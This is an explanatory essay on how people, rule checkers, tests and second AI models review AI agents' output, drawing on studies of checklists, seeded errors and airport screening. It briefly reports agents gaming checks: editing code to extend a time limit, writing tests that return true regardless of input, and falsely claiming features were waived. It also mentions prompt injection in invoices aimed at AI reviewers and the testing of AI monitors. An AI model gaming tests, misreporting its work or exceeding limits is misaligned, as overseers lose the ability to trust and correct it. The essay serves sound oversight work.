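To check for an off-by-one error, the reviewer could make a small test file in which a fly starts walking at frame 100, run the agent's code on it, and see whether the walking period starts at frame 100 or 101. A bookkeeper can run a similar test with invoices dated 31 October and 1 November, to see whether each ends up in the right month.

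### When checking the output is enough

Checking the output is enough when the reviewer can compare all of it with something known to be right, and nobody will rely on how the agent produced it. If an agent sorts a list of suppliers by name, the reviewer can confirm that the list is in order and no supplier is missing without knowing how the agent sorted it. A single ledger entry is similar, because the documents determine what it should contain.

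The reviewer also has to check the method if nobody knows the right answer. The fly researchers could compare the agent's figures with known ones only because they had built the task as a test. A scientist who gives an agent new data has no known figures to compare, and has to judge the work mostly by its method. The same is true of a sales forecast, or an estimate of how much tax a company will owe next year.

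The method also matters if the company will reuse it or people have to defend it, as scientists do when they publish and accountants do in an audit.

An agent can produce a good-looking result by breaking a rule. Passi and Singh describe how, when Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, some experiments ran over the time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who looked only at the results could easily have missed this.

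A reviewer can check the method without reading the whole trace. They can find out which records the calculation used, which ones the agent left out and what formula it applied, and then run the same code on a small case with a known answer. Running the whole task again also helps, because one success shows only that the agent can sometimes do it.

A reviewer can check a method more easily if someone specified it beforehand. The fly team argued about how much to put in the agent's instructions. Detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" to the agent, which made the task less of a test, while sparse ones made the agent's own assumptions easier to see. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but the detailed ones cost more to run. A company that wants correct invoices doesn't need to worry about making the task too easy. If it writes "average each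 fly first" or "use the tax rate on the invoice date" into the instructions, the reviewer can check the work against that sentence.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A stricter version of the second step makes reviewers commit to their own answer before they can see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people. It also tested two other ways to make people think first, a delay before the AI's answer appeared and a button they had to press to see it. People followed wrong AI advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so some of the reviewers who most need help may benefit less.

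Deciding first can also make people ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They found the AI's advice less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. They took no longer to complete the task.

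People can still be swayed after deciding. The physicians in the dermatology experiment answered alone before they saw CORA's answer, yet they gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. Every physician answered first, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped. It does show that recording an answer is weak protection if people can change it without giving a reason. A reviewer who changes an answer after seeing the agent's should have to write down the evidence for the change, such as a line in the delivery note.

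The radiologists may have lost no time because they had to study each X-ray anyway. But in the earlier example, matching an invoice by hand takes five minutes, so a bookkeeper who worked out every entry before looking at the agent's would save no time by using the agent. A ten-second estimate for each of the 350 invoices checked in a week takes about an hour. It makes sense to work out a full answer first for the 40 large invoices and for judgements that the documents don't settle, and only estimate the rest.

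### Surgical checklists

A checklist seems an obvious way to get reviewers to follow all these steps. The best-known evidence comes from surgery, where Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item list from the World Health Organization in eight hospitals around the world. The surgical team stopped to confirm items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. The items included the patient's identity, the place to operate and the number of sponges used.

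Deaths and complications fell sharply, and thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist. Ontario then required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared operations before and after hospitals introduced the checklist and found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

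| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | 101 Ontario hospitals (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Introduction | A local leader, training and a visit from the researchers | No formal team training required |
| Evidence of use | Patients who received all six measured safety steps rose from 34% to 57% | Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

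The checklist may still have helped in Ontario, where the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. Ontario's patients also started with a lower risk, and in the four richer hospitals of the 2009 study the fall in deaths wasn't statistically significant. But complications in those four hospitals fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, and Ontario had no comparable drop. Neither study had a comparison group, so some of the 2009 improvement may have come from staff knowing that researchers were watching.

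Results were better in Scotland. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, reports a study there in which deaths among surgical patients fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no such trend among patients who didn't have surgery. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so other parts of the programme may have contributed to the fall.

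Poor use of the checklist could explain much of Ontario's result. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said teams used the list incompletely and inconsistently, and several said staff marked it complete when it wasn't. One Ontario surgeon said nurses did this because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Only 22 of the 607 physicians invited gave an interview, so the interviews can't show how common this was. Similarly, Colorado hospitals reported that using the checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey found inconsistent use (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*).

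Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. For those patients, the odds of death were 77% lower than before the checklist was introduced. The odds were no lower for patients whose checklist was partly complete. The checklist probably doesn't explain all of this difference, because teams may skip items in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

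### Reading code with and without a checklist

Reviewing an agent's work is more like inspecting software than preparing for surgery. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) distinguishes three inspection methods. In ad hoc reading, reviewers rely on their own experience. In checklist-based reading, they work through a list of possible problems. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the viewpoint of someone who will use the work, such as a tester or a customer.

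In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, mostly professional developers, to review 160 lines of code with two security flaws. The code wrote users' passwords to a log file and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method. Some reviewers got no special instructions, and the rest were told to look for security problems. Two of the groups told to do this also got a checklist that covered both flaws.

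| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security problems, with a 7-item checklist | 46% | 68% |

The instruction had a large effect, and neither checklist added a significant benefit, though with around 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Many reviewers who weren't given the instruction said they had focused on something else, such as readability. Those who looked for security problems but still missed MD5 mostly blamed a lack of knowledge, which a checklist item doesn't supply.

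This result is more encouraging than those from the experiments with warnings that AI makes mistakes. A specific instruction such as "look for tax rates that changed in July" may work where "check carefully" doesn't. But all the planted flaws were security flaws, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction made people miss other kinds of bug.

Other experiments have found little benefit from checklists too. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance* (2022), Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues gave 70 developers, most of them new to reviewing, three pieces of code. A checklist that led them through the review step by step helped with the small piece, and an ordinary one helped with one of the larger pieces, but there was no strong effect overall. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers without guidance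 found 43% of defects and those with a checklist found 35%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Assigning each reviewer a perspective to review from seems more promising. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) summarises several experiments, some with professional developers, in which this worked better than checklists or other techniques. Most of the reviewers were looking for errors in descriptions of what software should do, which are closer to an agent's report than to its code. But Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite other studies that found no benefit from such explicit strategies, and evidence that reviewers accept checklists more readily.

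A team can try this on important work with little effort. One person could read a month's reconciliation as a supplier who wants the right payment, and another as a tax inspector who wants a document behind every deduction. Even if neither reviews better than before, they are likely to open different documents.

### How to make a checklist hard to tick without checking

A checklist changes what people do only if they stop and use it. In a project report from AHRQ (2024), the US agency for healthcare quality, always stopping at the three critical points was associated with more averted complications among surgical teams. Better teams may also be more likely to stop, so stopping may not be what averted the complications.

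People also go through the items in different ways. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist* describes UK hospitals where staff read the checks aloud to everyone present, though some colleagues carried on with other work. At a hospital in a low-income country, one nurse ticked the boxes alone, based on what seemed to have happened. A bookkeeper who fills in a review form after approving the invoices is doing much the same.

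Wording checklist items differently could make it harder to complete them without doing the check. A reviewer can tick "delivery note checked" without opening the delivery note, but if the item is to write down the quantity, they have to find it somewhere.

| Easy to tick without checking | Requires an answer |
|---|---|
| Delivery note checked | Quantity on the delivery note |
| Tax rate correct | Tax rate, and the date it took effect |
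| No duplicates | Number of ledger entries with this invoice number |
| Nothing missing | Number of invoices in the mailbox and in the ledger |

None of these experiments tested this kind of wording. A reviewer in a hurry could copy the quantity from the agent's entry, but a colleague can catch that by comparing a few answers with the documents. The form should also let reviewers write "not checked" without always blocking payment of a small invoice. If an invoice can't be paid until every line is complete, people will fill in lines they haven't checked, as the nurses in Ontario reportedly did.

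## Checks done by software and by other AI models

Software can do several steps of a review, such as counting the invoices in the mailbox and in the ledger, for all 2,000 invoices a week. These checks can use a fixed rule, a test, a formal proof or a second AI model. The table starts with the checks that are easiest to rely on in everyday work. A formal proof is stronger than a test, but few office tasks allow one.

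| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or reconciliation | The output meets the exact condition somebody wrote | Conditions nobody wrote, and wrong source documents |
| Test | The software gives the expected result on the inputs tried | Other inputs, and whether the expected result is right |
| Formal proof | The software meets its specification for every input | Whether the specification is right, and facts about the world |
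| Second AI model | The model reported no problem in the material it received | Errors the model misses, and anything absent from the material |

### Rules and reconciliations

A fixed rule checks an output against a precisely written condition. A reconciliation is a rule that compares two records that should agree. The bookkeeper's acceptance criteria for an ordinary invoice are easy to turn into rules, because each compares one number or date with another. But if a supplier bills the same delivery twice under two invoice numbers, a rule that looks for repeated invoice numbers passes both.

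*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) compares a simple rule checker with AI reviewers. In the system it studies, AI agents change the settings of routers, the devices that direct network traffic, and the system then collects a file of evidence that the change worked. The researchers took six valid files and made four altered versions of each, every one with a single visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or a summary presented as a router's raw output. Two AI models judged each file three times and accepted every file every time, including the 24 altered ones. The rule checker accepted the six valid files and rejected all 24 altered ones.

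The comparison gives the rules an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the checker for exactly those four defects. The system's ordinary rules had also passed all 24 altered files. One of the models was GPT-5.4 mini, and a larger model might have done better. Still, once someone can describe a defect exactly, writing a rule for it seems safer than relying on a model to notice it.

Rules should also cover where and when evidence was produced. In another part of the study, a checker that judged only the content accepted all 27 files whose evidence came from the wrong router, belonged to another record or predated a fault. Rules about source and time rejected all 27. For the bookkeeper, such a rule would stop Tuesday's bank balance from being used to confirm a payment made on Wednesday.

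### Tests, and who wrote them

A test runs software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) found in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* that software can pass many tests and still barely work. They had Claude agents write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from the manuals. One of these, make, builds other software from its source code. The agents' version passed all the tests the agents had written and went through more than 20 audits by other agents, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software with it, and the repairs took about another week.

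The agents' version of less, a program for reading text files, accepted eleven options and then ignored them. This fault remained after four audits and a set of 1,221 tests, of which 1,217 passed. Some of the agents' tests checked only that a program accepted an option, not that the option had any effect.

However, when the researchers fed random input to both versions, the agents' finished programs were typically as reliable as the human-written ones, and often more so.

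A test is weakest when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the test, because the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Suppose a tax rate rose from 19% to 21% in July and the agent doesn't know. Its code charges 19%, its test expects 19%, and the test passes. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system in which an agent improves its code by running tests it has written itself. Most of the system's failures were programs that passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's hidden ones. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that a wrong test can also lead the agent to repair the wrong thing.

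*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared small samples of test files and found no large gap between agents and people in how strictly the tests checked results. It isn't obvious that agents would do better by writing more tests. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study in which agents wrote tests about as often for the tasks they failed as for those they solved.

It helps to take the expected result from another source, such as the tax authority's published rates or a set of invoices that an accountant has already checked. Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review*, an article for AI engineers, recommends deriving the checks from the specification before the code exists.

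### Formal proof

A formal proof shows that a program meets its specification for every input, including those nobody thought to test. The specification, which somebody has to write, is a mathematical statement of what the program must do. Software called a proof checker confirms each logical step of the proof. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so an agent can write it without anyone having to trust the agent.

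But the specification may be wrong. Suppose a program is meant to sort suppliers, and the specification requires only that it return a list in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification also has to require that every supplier in the input appears in the output. People can easily overlook a gap like this, as programmers often did with AI-written assertions, which are small pieces of specification.

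A proof also cannot establish facts about the world. A company could prove that its payment program never pays the same ledger entry twice, but it could not prove that the ten boxes listed in the entry arrived.

### A second model as reviewer

An AI model can read free text and notice problems that nobody has written a rule for. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. Together, the eleven systems caught 93.

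The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that it was missing. A fixed rule may work better here, since software can easily check whether a required statement is present.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Together, the eleven systems made 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper. Many probably repeat each other, and some may point out real flaws in the original papers, but a person who wanted to find all 93 errors would have to sort through the comments.

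Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms as well as missed errors in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and also gave the AI reviewers clean copies. The best system in each field caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine learning papers. For most systems, less than 10% of the objections to clean copies were clearly false. But among objections to the mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These figures are approximate because other AI models judged most of the objections, with a human check on only one paper.

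The choice of model and the instructions both made a large difference. With the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Claude Code caught 29% with that request and 61% with detailed instructions. It could run code in both cases but wrote scripts to check the papers' figures only when it had the detailed instructions.

Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did. Skepthical, the research team's own system, has to open them. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for Claude Code. Opening the papers gave no advantage in machine learning, probably because the literature was already in the models' training data. A company's delivery notes aren't in any model's training data, so a company that wants an AI reviewer to open them should make that step compulsory.

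### Facts that never reach the reviewer

An AI reviewer can also miss an error when it relies on misleading output from another program. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. One of its tools searched for documents from 1920 and printed "Found 20 document(s)". The archive held 4,772, but the tool could return at most 20. An AI reviewer that checked the answer "exactly 20 documents" against this output had no reason to reject it.

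Jeffries had three AI models judge 30 false answers of this kind, about how far a search had reached, how many results existed or which page a passage was on. The models accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments. Jeffries then rewrote the tools' output to state its limits, for example "Showing the first 20 of 4772", and the same models rejected the same answers in all 90. The test contained only false answers, so it can't show whether the clearer output also made the models reject correct ones.

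Asking a better question didn't make up for missing facts. In a separate test, two models each judged 46 false answers that agents had given. The models accepted the answers in 90 of 92 judgements when asked whether they were correct and shown only the original output. They rejected all of them when also given the missing facts.

Clearer output barely helped with another kind of error, in which an answer gave a document's number in place of a scanned page's number. Acceptances fell from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30. A company could prevent that error by giving the two kinds of number different formats and adding a rule that rejects the wrong one.

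A person who read only the tool's output would probably have accepted the 20 documents too. If an invoice agent's mailbox tool returns at most 100 messages, both the agent and its reviewer may believe that October had 100 invoices. Counting the messages directly on the mail server would reveal the error.

### Shared blind spots

Adding a second reviewer helps most when the two miss different errors. Suppose each misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 30% still get through.

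Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share $m$ of the errors, and $r$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m).$$

Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations from 0.2 to 0.54 between different AI reviewers, and 0.27 between two of the best. The table applies some of these values to a batch with 50 wrong invoices.

| Correlation between misses | Errors both reviewers miss | Wrong invoices that escape (of 50) |
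|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% | 4.5 |
| 0.27 | 15% | 7 |
| 0.54 | 20% | 10 |
| 1 (identical) | 30% | 15 |

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. A review by Claude found 56 and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, fewer than the 96 expected if the two reviews were independent. Two reviews by Claude found only 64 in total. But two by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The figures are uncertain because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the errors, and Claude found as few as 29 errors in another run.

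Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often picked a wrong one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that comparing models' answers reveals no contradiction when the models share a consistent error.

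People may differ from each other more than models do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21%, and two people's by 3%. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have steered them towards the same obvious ones. GPT-5.2's criticisms scored higher overall than those of the best-rated human reviewer, and about a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing a person had raised. A company that already has two AI reviewers may still gain more from adding a person than a third model.

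A team that uses several reviewers to catch more errors has to act whenever any one of them objects, which also produces more false alarms. If two reviewers each independently flag 5% of 950 correct invoices, false alarms rise from about 48 with one reviewer to about 93 with both.

### The case for not reading every output

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that software teams should stop requiring people to review code. For every change, agents can now look for defects, enforce standards and explain the code to colleagues. People can't keep up with the code that agents produce, so they approve changes that look right and pass the tests. Their approval gives the team false assurance and still delays the work. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change, and that people review only high-risk changes, new designs and cases the agents flag as uncertain.

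A company that pays people to read everything may get very little extra safety, and much of the evidence supports this. People missed about half of the errors in several experiments, and a classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers mostly approved.

Some teams have already stopped having people review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at StrongDM, a security software company, with the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Willison saw the team demonstrate its system. At first the team relied on ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that returned "true" whatever the input. The team now judges the software by how it behaves in scenarios, which describe what a user wants to get done. It often stores the scenarios outside the codebase, where the agents can't rewrite them to match a faulty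 program.

The team also built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real ones. It measures the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

Judging software by its behaviour can reveal missing features that repeated audits don't find, as it did with `make`. A person reading thousands of lines of code might easily have overlooked them too.

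There is still little evidence that agents are better reviewers than people. Monperrus reports no new experiment and calls for a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers, because without one, claims about which is better "rest on proxy evidence". McCarthy gives no figures for how many errors reach StrongDM's customers. An AI model also does some of the judging in StrongDM's scenarios, and it may miss the same errors as the agents that wrote the code.

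### The case for keeping people

A scenario can show whether software does what somebody wanted only if that person knew what they wanted. Shafique and colleagues started from published manuals, which are much clearer than the instructions for most office jobs. Even so, one manual contradicted itself, and many gaps became apparent only once the agents were writing code. When neither the manual nor the tests settled a question, a person had to decide. The agents also skipped some features and falsely claimed that someone had waived them.

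Some choices depend on values. Suppose the company is short of cash, and the agent pays large suppliers on time and makes small ones wait. Every amount is correct and the payments pass every rule, but the owner may think this is unfair. Monperrus considers a similar objection, about a software change that violates users' privacy, and replies that such questions belong in planning and in monitoring after release. That works if somebody foresees the choice, but agents make many choices that nobody planned for, and someone has to look at finished work to discover them.

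Other errors get through because no test covers them. For example, no test checked whether the eleven options in `less` did anything. People overlook omissions too, so such errors are a better reason to have someone who knows the job use the result than to have someone read every line.

AI reviewers are also vulnerable to prompt injection, such as a line in an invoice that tells the reviewing model to approve it. Monperrus accepts that this problem has no complete solution.

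The case for dropping human reading is strongest for software that a company can run thousands of times before anyone depends on it. It is much weaker for a sales forecast, because nobody can tell whether the forecast was right until the year is over. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) argues that agents can do much of the reading, but that every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to release it. Two years earlier, Osmani had advised developers to review every line of AI-generated code.

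### Setting the criteria and auditing the checkers

Even if software and models do most of the checking, people still have to decide what counts as correct. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, describe this as a shift from reviewing lines of code to defining the criterion, which includes asking whether an agent's own test checks the right thing. They add that no fixed criterion can settle how much a research question matters to patients or society. They also warn that someone who has never designed an analysis can't judge whether an agent is doing one properly, so the people who set the criteria need experience of the work.

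For the bookkeeper, setting the criteria means deciding whether a 2% price difference counts as a match, which record to believe when two disagree, and which payments a person must always review. It also means keeping the test invoices and their correct answers where the agent can't edit them.

The checkers also need auditing, which the bookkeeper can do by reviewing a random sample of the invoices they all passed. An error in that sample is especially informative because every checker missed it. The bookkeeper should then find out what each checker received, since replacing the AI reviewer's model won't help if the reviewer never received the delivery note.

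An agent can do part of this work. Jeffries gave a coding agent the archive system's source code and asked it to look for tools whose output left out important limits. It found twelve problems that Jeffries hadn't catalogued, and separate searches found similar ones in two well-known open-source agent systems. But Jeffries had written the instructions knowing what kinds of fault to expect. Shafique and colleagues' auditing agents sometimes reported faults that didn't exist. One audit of grep, a text search program, led to a change that broke a correct feature, and the next audit had to reverse it. A person should therefore confirm a reported fault before anyone changes the system.

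## Testing whether the reviewers catch errors

To test whether its reviewers catch errors, a company can place known errors, called seeded errors, among the AI agents' outputs and count how many the reviewers report.

Ordinary work rarely contains enough errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. In a discussion of AI graders, Jarmak points out that if 2% of outputs are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two, so a single miss changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

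Few organisations seem to have tested their own reviewers of agents' work this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes such tests for AI developers. Apollo has already planted failures in agents' traces to see what the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people behind those monitors. The experiment with 1,053 testers measured how hired participants answered permission prompts, which is a different job from theirs.

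### Making seeded errors realistic

The best source of seeded errors is a record of mistakes the agent has made. In the test of an AI reviewer described earlier, Lijo planted figures from an old period, year-to-date figures in place of quarterly ones, another company's figures, transposed digits and margins calculated from the wrong number. All of these look plausible until someone checks the source. For invoices, the equivalents might be last year's tax rate, or the quantity ordered in place of the quantity delivered.

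Some planted errors should be omissions, such as an invoice missing from the ledger, because omissions were the only errors that all eleven AI systems missed in Litvak's test. Litvak cautions that nobody knows how closely the planted errors in that test resemble the errors in real papers. A company can reduce this problem by matching its mix of planted errors to the errors its audits find, and by reporting the catch rate for each kind.

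Making test cases realistic can take a lot of work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, mixes invented cases with real ones. Staff first studied how the police package evidence and word their requests. They then gave each invented case a false name, a street address in the city, a plausible offence and the usual police packaging. At first they asked a police officer to submit the requests, because analysts can see who made them. Between 2015 and 2018, the laboratory submitted 973 of these cases, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

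An invoice with a planted error should carry the agent's usual note that everything matches. Otherwise, reviewers may notice the missing note before they notice the error.

### Keeping seeded errors out of live use

If a reviewer misses a seeded invoice, the company might pay it. The safest design changes only what the reviewer sees and leaves the correct entry in the ledger. Where that isn't possible, someone outside the review team should keep a list of the seeds, have the payment system block everything on it, and account for each one before Friday's payments. The company should also keep the seeds out of its accounts and any examples it uses to instruct or train the agent.

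The Houston laboratory had a similar problem with fingerprints. Its staff put their own prints on the test evidence, and the laboratory entered matching records under false names in the local database. It invented only property and other non-violent crimes, because its rules send prints from those cases to the local database, not the state or federal ones. A separate quality division, which reports directly to senior management, prepares the cases and knows the expected answers.

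Seeds can also show whether a rejection has any effect. Jarmak warns that a system can record a reviewer's rejection and still let the work go ahead. At Manji's company, a script similarly merged changes that had failed a required test. To test for this, someone could reject a seeded invoice and, before the block on seeds applies, check whether it is still in Thursday's draft batch.

### How many to insert, and what the result means

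Airports that use this method insert false threats into 1% to 4% of bags. At a rate of 3%, a bookkeeper who checks 350 invoices a week would get about ten planted errors a week and spend a total of 40 minutes checking them. After two weeks, there would be about 20.

Suppose the bookkeeper catches 12 of the 20. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 81%. If the bookkeeper also reported 30 real errors in those two weeks, and caught real errors at the same rate, the number present was about

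$$\frac{30}{0.6} = 50,$$

so about 20 escaped. But the interval for the catch rate allows anything from about 7 escaped errors to about 53. With 100 seeds and 60 caught, the range would narrow to between 13 and 30. Twenty seeds are enough to expose a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but they can't show whether a new checklist has raised the catch rate from 60% to 70%.

The estimate also depends on the seeds being as hard to find as real errors. If the bookkeeper catches 60% of the seeds but only 50% of the real errors, 30 errors escaped rather than 20. Somebody also has to confirm that the 30 reported errors are real, or false alarms will inflate the total. That check shows how many false alarms the bookkeeper raises.

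Where software filters the work first, the company should plant errors before the filter and record how far each one gets. Suppose the software flags 80 of 100 planted errors, and the reviewers have time to open 40 of those and recognise 30. The reviewers catch 75% of the planted errors they open, but the whole process catches 30%. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the whole process for this reason. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 traces a week and people review about 50 of them, so testing only the people would cover very little of the process.

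### False bombs in airport X-rays

Airports have the most experience with seeded errors. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. When a screener presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the machine added it. If it didn't, staff search the bag. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace its principles to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

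The images are meant both to measure performance and to make threats less rare. Airports can't easily tell whether this helps screeners find real bombs, because real bombs are so rare. Laboratory evidence is encouraging but limited. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 people searched for two rare letters. When the researchers mixed in extra displays with known targets and gave feedback on them, detection in the ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no detectable increase in false alarms.

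However, the benefit didn't spread to other targets. In another experiment, some people saw only one of the two letters in the extra displays, and they got no better at finding the other. Eye-tracking suggested that this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, and didn't search more of the display. A company that plants only wrong tax rates may therefore make its reviewers better at finding those but not duplicate invoices.

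The extra displays also doubled the share that contained a target, from 20% to 40%. Airports add threats to only about 3% of bags, though that is still far more than the share that contain real bombs. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit would remain at 3%.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined whether the images measure the right skill in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They compared 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at a European airport with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the false images also did better in the covert tests, but screeners overall caught a larger share of the false images than of the real items, of which they found 79%. A score on seeded errors may therefore be better for comparing reviewers, or one month with another,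 than for estimating how many real errors they catch.

Comparing individual screeners took a lot of data. In most half-years, Buser and colleagues needed 93 to 142 images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 if the result affects someone's job, which took 159 to 324 images. A bookkeeper who gets ten seeds a week would need four to seven months to see that many.

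Screeners caught a larger share of the false images over the four years, but they may have either improved or learned to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more once screeners catch about 90% of the images, starting with the easiest to detect.

US airports had trouble running the tests. In Senate testimony for the US government's audit office, Grover (2016, *Aviation Security*) reported that nearly 14% of airports submitted no threat-image results in 2013. Software problems had also kept the images switched off for long periods on some new machines. The security agency separately had local staff carry out covert tests. When it hired a contractor to repeat these at 40 airports, screeners did worse at most of them, so the local results had probably overstated how well screeners did. The agency hadn't yet established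 why, but the difference is a good reason to have someone from outside the department run the test.

### Estimating unfound errors from two reviewers

A team can also estimate how many errors remain without planting any, by having two people review the same work separately. Suppose one finds 24 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 are the same. The second reviewer caught 12 of the first reviewer's 24, or half. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding all the other errors, their 20 must be half of the total, $N$:

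$$\frac{12}{24} = \frac{20}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{24 \times 20}{12} = 40.$$

Together they found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different errors, so about 8 are still unfound. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's use in software inspection to 1992. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, explain that a team can use the estimate to decide whether to inspect the work again.

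The calculation assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. If neither knows that a tax rate changed in July, neither will find the errors caused by the change. With 20 such errors, the true total would be 60 and 28 would be unfound, but the calculation would still give 40 and 8. Errors that are easy for both reviewers to find also make the estimate too low, because they increase the overlap.

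In Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 102 errors, which would leave 17 unfound, when there were really 65. The method also underestimates when the inspectors are human. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of it is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimation is substantial.

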